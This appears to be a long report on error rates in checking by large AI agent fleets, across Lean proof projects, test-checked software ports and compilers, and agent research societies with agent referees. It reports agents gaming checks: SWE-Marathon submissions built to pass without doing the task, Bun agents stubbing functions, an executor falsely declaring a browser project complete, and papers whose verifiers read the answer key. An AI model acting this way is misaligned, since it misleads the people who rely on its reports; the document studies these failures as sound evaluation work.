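After 20 hours, the P versus NP project had refuted five claims and proved 457. The refuted share, about 1%, is not an error rate, because the thinkers discard many weak arguments before anyone writes them in Lean, and a false claim stays on the list until somebody refutes it. In one program, 397 of the 513 lemmas still had no proof, and some of them may be false.

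Readers can't calculate an error rate for the Fermat run either, because Anthropic published only a selection of passages from the agents' reasoning, most of them chosen by Claude. The passages show that agent reviewers sometimes approved false lemmas and that other agents sometimes caught them, but not how often either happened.

Gusev and Bernal Neira give a different kind of count for an earlier project on the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. Claude began with more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 agents and produced one major partial result. Most of the ideas evidently led nowhere, but the agents may have abandoned them without ever wrongly accepting them.

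The most detailed counts come from the textbook project that Gloeckle and colleagues describe. Of the agents that submitted a change and reached a recorded outcome, 3,490 had it merged, 589 had it approved but not merged because of technical problems, and 976 (about 19%) used up all ten rounds of revision without approval. The 19% figure leaves out agents that stopped when the system restarted. It also includes changes that failed because of poor code or conflicts with other agents' work, so it is not the share of mathematical arguments that were wrong.

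These numbers include only the work that the checks rejected. Estimating the reviewers' false acceptance rate would require examining the work they accepted. Gloeckle and colleagues checked key statements by hand and were confident in the overall result, but they warned that some translations might be wrong. Meek and colleagues later used language models to audit the released project and two others, one of them their own, and found recurring mistranslations that Lean could not have detected.

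In the textbook project, agents defined the Bender–Knuth involution twice, for different parts of the book, and got it wrong both times. The involution exchanges certain entries in a table of numbers, and the book takes five pages to define it. One of the agents' versions ignored a rule for matching entries, and the other chose entries from the wrong end of a row. The project's reviewing agents missed both errors.

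Other agents then built on these definitions. When a lemma was true under the wrong definition, they proved it and Lean accepted the proof. When a lemma was false, they left comments and even counterexamples, but did not trace the problem to the definition and fix it. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the reviewers made this problem worse by insisting that changes should not break existing code. The researchers had to interrupt the run several times and start separate agents to investigate problems that affected the whole project.

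Lean did help to expose the mistake, because some lemmas that should have been provable were not. Projects can deliberately look for mistakes this way. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), the Lean library Tau Ceti treats definitions written by AI as untrusted at first. Confidence in them grows through adversarial review and through the results that agents later build on them. In another project, two reviewers must approve each statement, which is then locked before anyone writes a proof.

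### What a successful proof reveals about the checking

The finished runs show that large fleets can solve very hard problems when Lean does the final check. They provide little evidence of how well the agents check one another, because Lean keeps most of the agents' mistakes out of the final theorem.

Suppose a fleet writes 30,000 intermediate statements and 2% of them are false. If the reviewing agents catch 99% of the false ones, six get through. If they catch only half, 300 do. Agents will waste much more time in the second case, but they won't be able to prove any of the 300. If they eventually find a proof that doesn't use any false statement, the final theorem will be just as certain as in the first case.

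Without a mechanical checker, some of the 300 false statements could end up supporting the conclusion, and even six might be enough to invalidate it. A fleet's success with Lean is therefore weak evidence that the same agents would be reliable on work that only they check.

A formal proof also doesn't recover a good idea that an agent wrongly dismissed. For an open problem, nobody can say how many correct approaches the reviewers rejected before the fleet found one, or whether a fleet that failed had already discarded the right answer.

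Each result also comes from very few runs. Only Fermat's Last Theorem had a second successful run, under quite different conditions. Repeating the largest run would be expensive. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the Navier–Stokes work would have cost a customer from several million to about ten million dollars.

Failed runs could be more informative about the agents' checking, but companies say little about them. In OpenAI's project, the agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. More than half of the tokens therefore went to other problems, and the announcement reports a solution to only one of these, the Euler problem. It would be useful to know whether any of the groups of agents on the remaining problems believed they had found a proof, how many agents had approved it, and what showed that it was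 wrong.

According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, OpenAI later said that the same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems. That makes it very unlikely that the Navier–Stokes result was a lucky exception. But to work out how often such a fleet succeeds, we would also need to know how many problems it tried.

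## Large fleets whose code was checked by tests

Most software has no formal specification that a proof assistant could check it against. Fleets that write software therefore rely mainly on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Developers published accounts of these four projects in 2026:

| Project | Agents | Time | Code produced |
|---|---|---|---|
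| C compiler | 16 at once | two weeks | 100,000 lines |
| Port of Bun to the language Rust | about 64 at once | 11 days | about 1 million lines |
| Port of an internal Anthropic tool to TypeScript | hundreds in all | a weekend | 165,000 lines |
| Web browser | about 2,000 at once | about a week for the longest run | over 1 million lines |

The compiler project used 16 agents and the Bun port used 64, too few for either to count as a fleet. Both are still useful here because more people have looked for errors that their tests missed.

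### What a passing test shows

Suppose a worker writes a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The program passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 but fails for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A test suite will catch this error only if it includes a year like 1900, no matter how many times it is run.

A test suite checks code mechanically, so code can't pass just by looking plausible. But the suite's false acceptance rate depends on which cases it includes and which mistakes the workers make. Testing every case is rarely possible. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

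Human-written code has the same problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler has a bug. Every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs, and they reported more than 325 new bugs in three years.

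The test generator Csmith eventually stopped finding bugs in the leading compilers, but other methods still found many. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a test generator can stop finding bugs while the compiler still has some, because the generator never produces the kinds of program that trigger them.

### Tests that the agents can see

Coding agents usually run a project's tests as they work and revise the code until it passes. This helps them find mistakes, but it also makes passing the tests weaker evidence that the code is correct. Similarly, a refuter's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct after a worker has revised the answer to satisfy the refuter.

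*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave single agents 20 large tasks, such as rebuilding a payment service or translating a big program into another language. Each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and the agents had two to ten hours. Most tasks came with tests that the agents could run freely, but stricter hidden checks decided the result. In 1,300 runs, none of the 13 combinations of model and agent software solved more than 30% of the tasks.

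A language model then examined 526 of the failures and found that the agent had checked its own work poorly in all but two. Better testing might therefore have exposed the fault before submission. The sample contained only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents test poorly and still succeed.

In about one run in ten, an agent submitted work designed to pass the checks without doing the task. None of the submissions the researchers caught earned credit, though they may have missed some that left no trace. The checks were harder to cheat than a single test suite because they combined several methods, including comparison with existing programs, speed limits and, for some applications, an agent that tried out the interface.

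Tests may also become less informative as a program grows. Desai and colleagues cite SpecBench, an earlier study in which the gap between agents' results on visible and hidden tests widened as the code got longer. If the same holds for fleets, passing every visible test is weaker evidence that a program works when it has a million lines than when it has a thousand.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

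In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, which took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. No agent was in charge. Each picked the next obvious problem, claimed it by writing a small file, and merged its change when done.

Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests, because the agents would solve the wrong problem if that passed the tests. The first tests came from existing compiler test suites and scripts that built well-known open-source programs. Carlini also watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check to stop commits that broke existing code.

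The 16 agents divided the work easily while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. But when they had to compile Linux, which is one enormous program, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault lay in the files from the new compiler, and the test could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead. This let different agents look for different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

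A reference program saves people from writing down the right answer to each test, but it can expose only mistakes that affect the programs someone chooses to compile.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini reported that it still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, that its own tools for the last steps of compilation were buggy, and that it failed to build some projects. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the changes often broke something else.

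Outside testers soon found errors that Carlini's list didn't mention. Regehr (2026), whose research group created Csmith and a similar tool called YARPGen, cites a test in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Many of the bugs involved converting numbers between types. In C, for example, negating an unsigned 8 should give 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as −8.

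Regehr then had the coding agent Codex fix each bug that YARPGen found. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 further tests with each tool found no more bugs. The compiler's failure rate on programs like the ones tested was therefore probably below one in 60,000, down from between 5% and 14%. Regehr still expects more bugs in the parts of C that the tools don't cover.

This is the best measurement of what the tests missed in any of the four projects. It was possible because other researchers had already built tools for finding compiler bugs, and the agents had not spent two weeks adjusting their code to pass those tools' tests. Few kinds of software have such tools. Carlini warns that when agents work alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, which is rarely true.

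### Porting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory errors kept causing crashes; Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

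The agents ran in about 50 *dynamic workflows*, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code for running tens to hundreds of agents. Claude writes a short program that starts the agents, gives them tasks and passes results between them. In the phase that fixed Rust compiler errors, 16 groups of four agents worked at once. In each group, one agent wrote a change, two tried to find something wrong with it, and the fourth applied the corrections, so half of the 64 agents were adversarial checkers.

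The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer caught a bug in code that looked plausible and compiled without errors. The code set a software library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to make every part compile, they put empty functions in place of some that didn't compile and wrote long comments explaining the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

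Bun already had a large test suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made about 1.4 million checks. At first, 972 test files had failures, but two days later only 23 did. Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that every test passed on every platform and that none had been skipped.

Tests can also reject correct work. One test passed only if Bun reported an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file without an error, so it failed the test.

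After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions (things that had worked in the old version but not in the new one). Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an agent translated a check that also performed a necessary step. Zig always runs such a check, but Rust leaves it out of release versions, so the step was missing from the program users received. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded.

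The team has fixed all 19 regressions, but that number isn't enough to judge how good the checking was. Sumner gives examples of the many bugs that reviewers caught, but doesn't say how many they caught, missed or raised by mistake. The 19 would be 1% of all errors if the reviewers and tests stopped 1,900, and 9% if they stopped 190. Both percentages could be too low, because some regressions may still be undiscovered.

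In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) reasonably asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch the bugs in a million new lines when they missed so many in the Zig version. Kelley created Zig and is not neutral, but the regressions confirm that the test suite had gaps. However, the tests had a narrower purpose in the port, because the new version only had to behave like the old one. Rust's compiler also ruled out some of the memory errors that the tests had missed before.

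A second test suite shows how much a perfect score depends on the suite. Bun is meant to replace an older program, Node.js, and Bun (2026) reports that the first stable Rust version passed 403 of Node's own 415 tests for ordinary web connections and 191 of 224 for encrypted ones. Many of the failures probably concern features that Bun never had, because the last series of Zig versions passed 106 fewer of the encryption tests. The failures are therefore a poor measure of the port's errors, but they would still affect a user who needs those features.

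The Bun port's record in practice is encouraging. Claude Code has used it since June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. The software company Prisma tested the port for a memory leak and a database failure that had affected the old version, and neither recurred. Heavy use usually exposes faults that many people encounter, but it often misses rare ones and those that give a wrong result without an error message.

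### Testing the tests

Anthropic has not published an error rate for the checking in dynamic workflows. According to its announcement, agents try to refute what other agents have found, and the run continues until the answers converge. However, copies of one model may converge on the same error. The announcement quotes satisfied customers, and Anthropic's later guide recommends several arrangements of checkers, but neither compares the accepted results with known answers.

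Anthropic's (2026) guide to moving large programs between languages describes a way to measure how well a test suite catches errors. The guide recommends that a team first run the suite on the original program to confirm that it passes, then on deliberately broken versions to confirm that it fails. If the team made 1,000 small breaks and the suite missed 50, the suite's false acceptance rate would be 5% for breaks of that kind. Changing 2,048 to 64 is the kind of break that could have revealed the gap in Bun's tests. As with other planted errors, the rate may differ for the mistakes that agents naturally make. The guide gives no results from such a test.

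Anthropic describes a project where a second set of tests found faults that the first had missed. Mike Krieger, who helps lead a product group at Anthropic, used hundreds of agents to move an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. The tool had no suitable test suite, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the outputs. The agents fixed the new version until all seven matched. Claude then designed a broader set of tests and ran it overnight, four nights in a row. Each run found more small problems or led to more repairs. Anthropic doesn't say how many problems there were.

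### A browser by 2,000 agents

Cursor's agents built a web browser called FastRender, the largest of the four projects and the one with the least formal checking. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains how the agents' organisation changed as the project grew.

At first, all the agents had equal status, which led to the lock failure and to agents avoiding hard tasks. Lin's team then divided the roles. A planner decided what to build, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether the work was finished. This worked better, but the slowest worker held everyone up. The team next removed the judge and had the executor make the plans. With too much to do, the executor stopped assigning enough tasks, did some of the work itself, and declared the project complete when it wasn't.

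In the final design, a main planner divided the project among other planners, which created tasks for the workers. Each worker had its own copy of the code and sent the planner a note about what it had done and any concerns. Workers' changes went into the shared code without review by a judge or quality-control agent. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, on several large machines, and that the project accumulated nearly 30,000 commits, or saved changes.

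The agents got feedback from the Rust compiler, from copies of the official web standards and from screenshots, which they compared with reference images. But they could merge work that contained small errors. When Lin's team had required every commit to be perfect, a single typo could stop the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Without that rule, the system reached about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin says the error rate stayed "small and constant", but doesn't give a figure. Lin suggests having an agent clean up a separate copy of the code before release.

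A constant rate is plausible for errors that the compiler reports. Suppose 1% of 1,000 commits an hour break something visibly, and agents repair each break in about half an hour. The code will then contain about five breaks at any moment, however long the run lasts. Suppose another 0.1% of commits introduce a fault that no compiler or test detects. Nobody repairs these faults, so one more accumulates every hour, and after a week the code contains 168.

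Some of the browser's problems were of this second kind, in code that could compile. Agents wrote code that gradually used up memory or got stuck, which a person would have noticed but the agents often didn't. They used outside libraries for parts that Lin had wanted them to write themselves, because the instructions had not ruled this out. One agent switched off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, while others were still working on it.

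Lin never meant the browser for real use and expected it to have flaws. Willison tried it and found pages readable and mostly right, with some obvious mistakes, such as a closing quotation mark that appeared several times in the wrong place. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5% of systems the company has rated. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. Hidden faults would also be harder to find and repair. The company analysed only the structure of the code and did not test whether the browser followed web standards.

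More agents produced more code. Lin reports that the amount of text the agents generated grew in proportion to their number, at least once the planners could divide the work. But the amount of code is a poor guide to what it can do. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how one person and a single agent spent three days writing a 20,000-line browser that could also display web pages. Nobody has published a comparison of the two browsers on the same tests.

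Lin counts agents, commits and tool calls, but not the defects left in the browser. Those defects matter more as output grows. If each of 30,000 commits had only a one-in-10,000 chance of leaving a hidden fault, the chain formula would give about a 5% chance that the finished browser had no hidden faults.

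## Large fleets whose research was checked by other agents

Fleets that do research rely heavily on agents to check other agents' work, because running a program can't settle many of their claims and people can't review the output fast enough. A software fleet can test its program by running it, but no program can test a claim such as that damage to a gene changes how brain cells make cholesterol. Gusev and Bernal Neira had agents work on five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents were producing notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs faster than the two researchers could review them, and a full review would take an estimated several months.

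### 936 agents and a journal

The most detailed evidence comes from a society of 936 agents that ran for 12 weeks in 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv. The agents belonged to 35 laboratories and wrote 936 papers. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and left the agents to write and debug the code and edit the papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

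The agents posted each study, with its code and data, to a shared server. A ledger linked 1.92 million numbers in the papers to the output files they came from. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with up to 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total. Other agents audited studies by recalculating the headline findings from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. In the last week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which had an agent as editor and a panel of agents as referees. The referees read only the text of each paper. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

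When a credit outage stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a false claim in each paper about what the code did. In one study, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced every failed attempt with the right answer.

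Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Accuracy fell from the reported 91.7% to 64.6% without the leak, and that result was not statistically significant.

An audit that recalculated the 91.7% from the saved output would probably have confirmed it, because the experiment did produce that number. The audits are good evidence that agents seldom invented or miscopied their headline figures, but much weaker evidence that the experiments measured what the papers claimed.

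### What the referees could tell from the text

Maier reports two tests of the journal's refereeing.

| Test | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Referees raised the flaw in a broken draft | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Referees raised the same objection to the corrected draft | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| A major criticism overturned the headline conclusion when an agent ran it as a script | 77 of 156 | 49% |
| A minor criticism did so | 24 of 120 | 20% |

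Suppose the journal accepts a draft whenever the referees don't raise the flaw. Its false acceptance rate is then 5 in 16, or 31%, and its false rejection rate is 10 in 16, or 63%. If half of the drafts that reach the journal are sound, about 55% of those it accepts will be sound, which is only slightly better than accepting drafts at random. If only one draft in 100 is sound, as on the hard problem in earlier sections, refereeing raises the share of sound drafts from 1% of those submitted to 1.2% of those accepted.

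With only 16 drafts of each kind, the true rates could be quite different. The referees' false acceptance rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%. The referees objected to the corrected drafts almost as often as to the broken ones because the corrected drafts disclosed the weakness, and the referees objected to the disclosure. The journal's editor wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

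A repeated objection can therefore be a false alarm even when it is true. Suppose a draft reports 90% accuracy without mentioning that the model had seen some of the answers, and the corrected version admits this and makes a more modest claim. A referee who writes "the model had seen some of the answers" is right both times, but only the first draft deserves rejection. A system that sends papers back until the objections stop would also encourage its workers to hide weaknesses, since that might get a paper through sooner than admitting them.

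The other test used criticisms that referees had already made. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the data that the papers' authors had deposited. Of the 101 criticisms that overturned a paper's headline conclusion, 24 had been labelled minor. Another 79 had been labelled major but did not overturn it.

Those 79 criticisms were not all false alarms, because a criticism can be correct without changing the main conclusion. The test also doesn't measure the false acceptance rate, because it covered only problems a referee had suspected. Maier doesn't say how the editor chose the 276 criticisms, so the shares might differ for the journal's other criticisms.

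Running the code changes the verdict because it adds evidence that the paper's text doesn't contain. A referee who reads only the text can suspect that a result depends on leaked answers but can't confirm it. A script can remove those answers and recalculate the result to show whether the conclusion still holds. For the three waiting submissions, the editor needed only to read the code.

The referees cost four cents a review, so they probably weren't using the strongest models at length, and better referees might catch more from the text. Still, all 21 hosted text-only judge setups the researchers examined failed a simple sanity check against text with scrambled words. Their scores may have depended more on a paper's vocabulary than on its argument.

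Many of the society's agents also shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models. A team in a protein-design competition reported a similar problem on a much smaller scale. According to Torres's (2026) summary of the team's account in *No. 036*, a separate reviewing agent helped but could not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

### Right numbers, wrong conclusions

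The agents were worse at interpreting results than at calculating them. Maier reports that 552 of their abstracts contained null results, meaning the experiment found no statistically significant effect. In 68% of those abstracts, the agents treated the null result as proof that there was no effect.

Suppose a change to a model raises its success rate from 50% to 60%. An agent that tries the old and new versions on 50 tasks each has only about a 17% chance of getting a significant result. If it writes "the change has no effect" whenever the result isn't significant, it will usually be wrong. Even if the new version scored ten percentage points higher in the test, the data would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a drop of about nine points to a gain of about 29.

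Rerunning the code would not catch this mistake, because it would reproduce the same result, and only the sentence describing that result is wrong. A checker would have to calculate the range of effects consistent with the data and compare it with the claim. The mistake is common among people and in the text that language models learn from, so a checker may well make it too. The journal's referees did notice some of the problem, flagging overclaiming in about three quarters of submissions.

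The agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. They once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a model provider returns when it receives too many requests, and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. An earlier section described a similar error, in which a system can record a crashed checker as a rejection.

However, the agents reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the studies, so they didn't simply declare success. They cited negative results as often as positive ones once the society gave both the same credit.

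### Were the papers better than human ones?

According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour calls for caution because it rests on ratings by two Gemini models, which compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints without seeing the authors' names. On a ten-point scale, they rated the agents' papers 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 points higher for keeping claims in line with the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty.

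These judges, like the journal's referees, read only the text, so they rated how rigorous the papers looked. A carefully described experiment can look very rigorous even if the answers leaked. The agents' advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The evidence on new ideas is more concrete. Many of the agents worked on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 of these studies with 166 papers accepted by major conferences. Of the conference papers, 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Accepted conference papers are a demanding standard, but the gap is large. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem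 in a test the agents had built themselves and proposed no fix.

### Ten thousand researchers and an unsettled result

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a larger society called Research City, with about 10,000 agents. That number includes every agent that has done research there, so they may not all have worked at the same time. A few hundred are principal investigators, which propose projects and direct groups of about a hundred agents each. One person, the "mayor", sets broad topics and controls the computing budget.

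In this society, agents do much of the checking before the research begins. Principal investigators submit proposals, and three judges score each one separately. One judges whether the method would support the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is bold enough. Laboratories submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens of them received funding. The panel can stop a badly designed experiment but can't catch errors made during the work.

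Agents called skeptics do the checking. They propose to replicate or refute earlier results and compete for funding like the other agents. They never exchange messages with the investigators they check. A skeptic loses no funding if its attempt to refute a claim fails, so it has less reason to exaggerate an objection.

The society's main result shows how hard it can be to settle a research claim. The mayor asked for better ways to train language models, and the laboratories tried "growth", which means building a large model from a smaller trained one. An early paper reported a small gain but left open whether the resources used to train the small model should count. Another laboratory found that this choice could change whether growth appeared to help.

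A different laboratory then rebuilt the whole experiment and counted the computing used for the small model. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computing. It trained each version three times, and the gap between the two methods was almost a hundred times larger than the variation among the ordinary training runs. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, but a mistake in the laboratory's code or data could have affected all the runs in the same way.

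Several laboratories that had never exchanged messages also tested the claim, and their answers differed. The disagreement kept the society from treating the 30% figure as established, but it doesn't show which laboratories are right. Even if they had all agreed, they might still have shared an error. The mayor has opened another round of funding to settle the question.

Separate laboratories can also be less independent than they seem. In one project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. If this had happened in a replication, one experiment could have looked like two that agreed.

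Asaria and colleagues also gave one group a task that it would probably fail. Only computer searches had established the best known limits on a famous quantity in combinatorics, and they asked the group to prove tighter limits with proofs simple enough to check by hand. The group found no such proof and did not invent one. It reported the tightest limits it could verify and explained where each method got stuck. A fleet's owner would want this behavior when there is no answer to find, but a single test is little evidence of how often it would happen.

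Nobody outside the project has reviewed the society's papers yet. Asaria and colleagues also haven't compared the society with an unorganised fleet that has the same computing budget, so it isn't clear how much the society's judges and skeptics improve the results.

### 1,946 agents and a mouse brain

In October 2026, researchers from OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research published a study in which agents interpreted an atlas of gene disruptions in mouse brains. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the atlas covers 1,947 disrupted genes and more than 7.7 million cells. A fleet of 1,946 agents connected the results with the scientific literature in 32 minutes. The researchers estimated, without timing anyone, that the same work would take a person months to a year.

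In one of the fleet's leads, disrupting the gene Dctn1 was associated with higher activity in genes that help produce cholesterol. The researchers thought this might point to a link between cholesterol transport and the loss of brain cells, but said the idea needs laboratory tests.

凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news article, says experts compared 20 pairs of reports, one by the fleet and one by a single agent, without knowing which was which. They assessed novelty, support from evidence, priority for further study and confidence. In 60 judgements, they preferred the fleet's report 45 times and the single agent's ten times, with five ties.

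An explanation can have all of these qualities and still be wrong. The experts didn't know why disrupting Dctn1 had this effect, so they could only judge which explanation was more convincing or more interesting, not whether either was correct. A novel explanation is often less likely to be true than a familiar one. The fleet also cited more than 700 sources in its largest task, compared with 11 for the single agent. A report with more sources will usually look better supported, whether or not the sources establish its conclusion.

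Such a preference would be evidence of accuracy only if experts tend to prefer correct explanations on problems with known answers. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports a related test with language models as judges. Several models scored how well each agent had worked on tasks with known answers. Runs with right answers scored 75.9% on average, and runs with wrong answers scored 58.7%. But many of the runs in the top-scoring tenth had wrong answers.

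Interpretation is also where agents in this field are weakest. *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* compares AI systems with human experts on single-cell analysis. The systems mostly handled standard calculations well but were less reliable than the experts at judgements such as identifying cell types. The fleet's preferred reports are best treated as a list of experiments to consider.

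### When AI reviews beat expert ones

There is strong evidence that AI can write good reviews of research papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, studied 124 papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a service that pays carefully chosen experts to review papers before they are sent to a journal. In a survey of 74 authors, 88% rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

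King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper once under the same instructions as the experts, and once with a specially written prompt and web access. They then had GPT-5.5, from a different company, compare the AI reviews with the human ones. King and Worthington report that GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and on every topic. Former journal editors also favoured the AI reviews when they judged a sample without knowing which were written by AI. Incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and the AI reviews cited no invented sources.

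The researchers rewrote human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge simply favored that style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as one model's bias, and it gives reason not to assume that human experts would check a fleet's papers better than agents do.

However, King and Worthington don't describe measuring how many known errors each reviewer caught. The papers were real drafts, and the comparison used no list of their mistakes, so it can't show what share each reviewer found. The lower rate of incorrect claims is closer to a measure of false alarms, but a review that made three times as many claims at a third of the error rate would contain just as many wrong ones. Length can also affect coverage. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns people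 had raised than a single human reviewer did, but that most of this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length.

The reviewers also had a different job from a fleet's checkers, which have to decide whether to publish, often without an editor. RapidPeer asks reviewers for comments that help an author revise, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper meets a journal's standard. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reads the result as a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers, and argues that the decision to publish still needs an accountable editor.

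A larger trial came closer to measuring error detection. AAAI-26, a 2026 artificial intelligence conference, added one AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors. But an error that neither the reviewers nor the paper's author noticed would not affect these ratings.

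Hamroun's experiment, described in an earlier section, did use known errors, and all four models missed many of them. This doesn't contradict King and Worthington, because a model's review can be more useful to an author than an expert's and still miss a fatal flaw, which the expert might miss too. Without seeing the code, the model and the expert would have the same difficulty detecting a script that secretly replaces failed attempts.

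### Size and difficulty

The 936-agent society grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, but its results don't establish how checking changes with size. The first laboratory received higher ratings, but its replication process explains them at least as well as its size does. The journal opened only in the last week, when the society was at its largest, so there are no earlier referee error rates for comparison.

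The mouse-brain study compared one agent with 1,946 agents, but it measured experts' preferences. Asaria and colleagues reported on one society, with one main research direction and a few funding rounds. King and Worthington compared individual reviews and did not study a fleet.

More agents may not bring proportionally more independent attempts. In controlled trials that Maier describes, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leading approach instead of exploring others. If that approach scored well because of leaked answers, many of the later papers could have the same fault.

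None of these projects compared its checkers' error rates on easier and harder problems. The 936-agent society mostly studied small language models, so an agent that doubted a result could rerun the code. A checker cannot do that when an experiment takes a year or costs millions of dollars, or when a claim is about a living brain and the checker has only the paper.

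## The measurements that would answer the question

Nobody has published an experiment in which fleets of different sizes work on the same hard problems, whose answers only the researchers know. Such an experiment could measure how often accepted answers are wrong, and whether that changes with fleet size or problem difficulty. The design below is an original proposal, though several of its parts come from recent work on testing agents.

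### The design

In each run, a fleet works on one problem and either delivers an answer or reports that it has none. Three things vary between runs:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Workers | 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 |
| Difficulty | a single attempt succeeds about 50%, 10% or 1% of the time, or the problem has no right answer |
| Checkers | copies of the workers' model, models from several companies, or models that also see the results of running the candidate's code |

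These settings give 48 combinations, or arms.

Single agents would attempt each problem about 100 times to estimate its difficulty. That is enough to sort problems into rough groups, but not to find the exact success rate of a hard one. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that all 100 attempts will fail. The problems with no right answer, such as requests to prove a false statement, would test whether a fleet can report that it has found nothing.

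Every run should have the same token budget, because otherwise a larger fleet might do better only by using more compute. If the budget covers 1,000 attempts, 1,000 workers get one attempt each, ten workers get 100 each, and a single worker gets all 1,000, starting afresh each time. The three kinds of checker should also have equal budgets.

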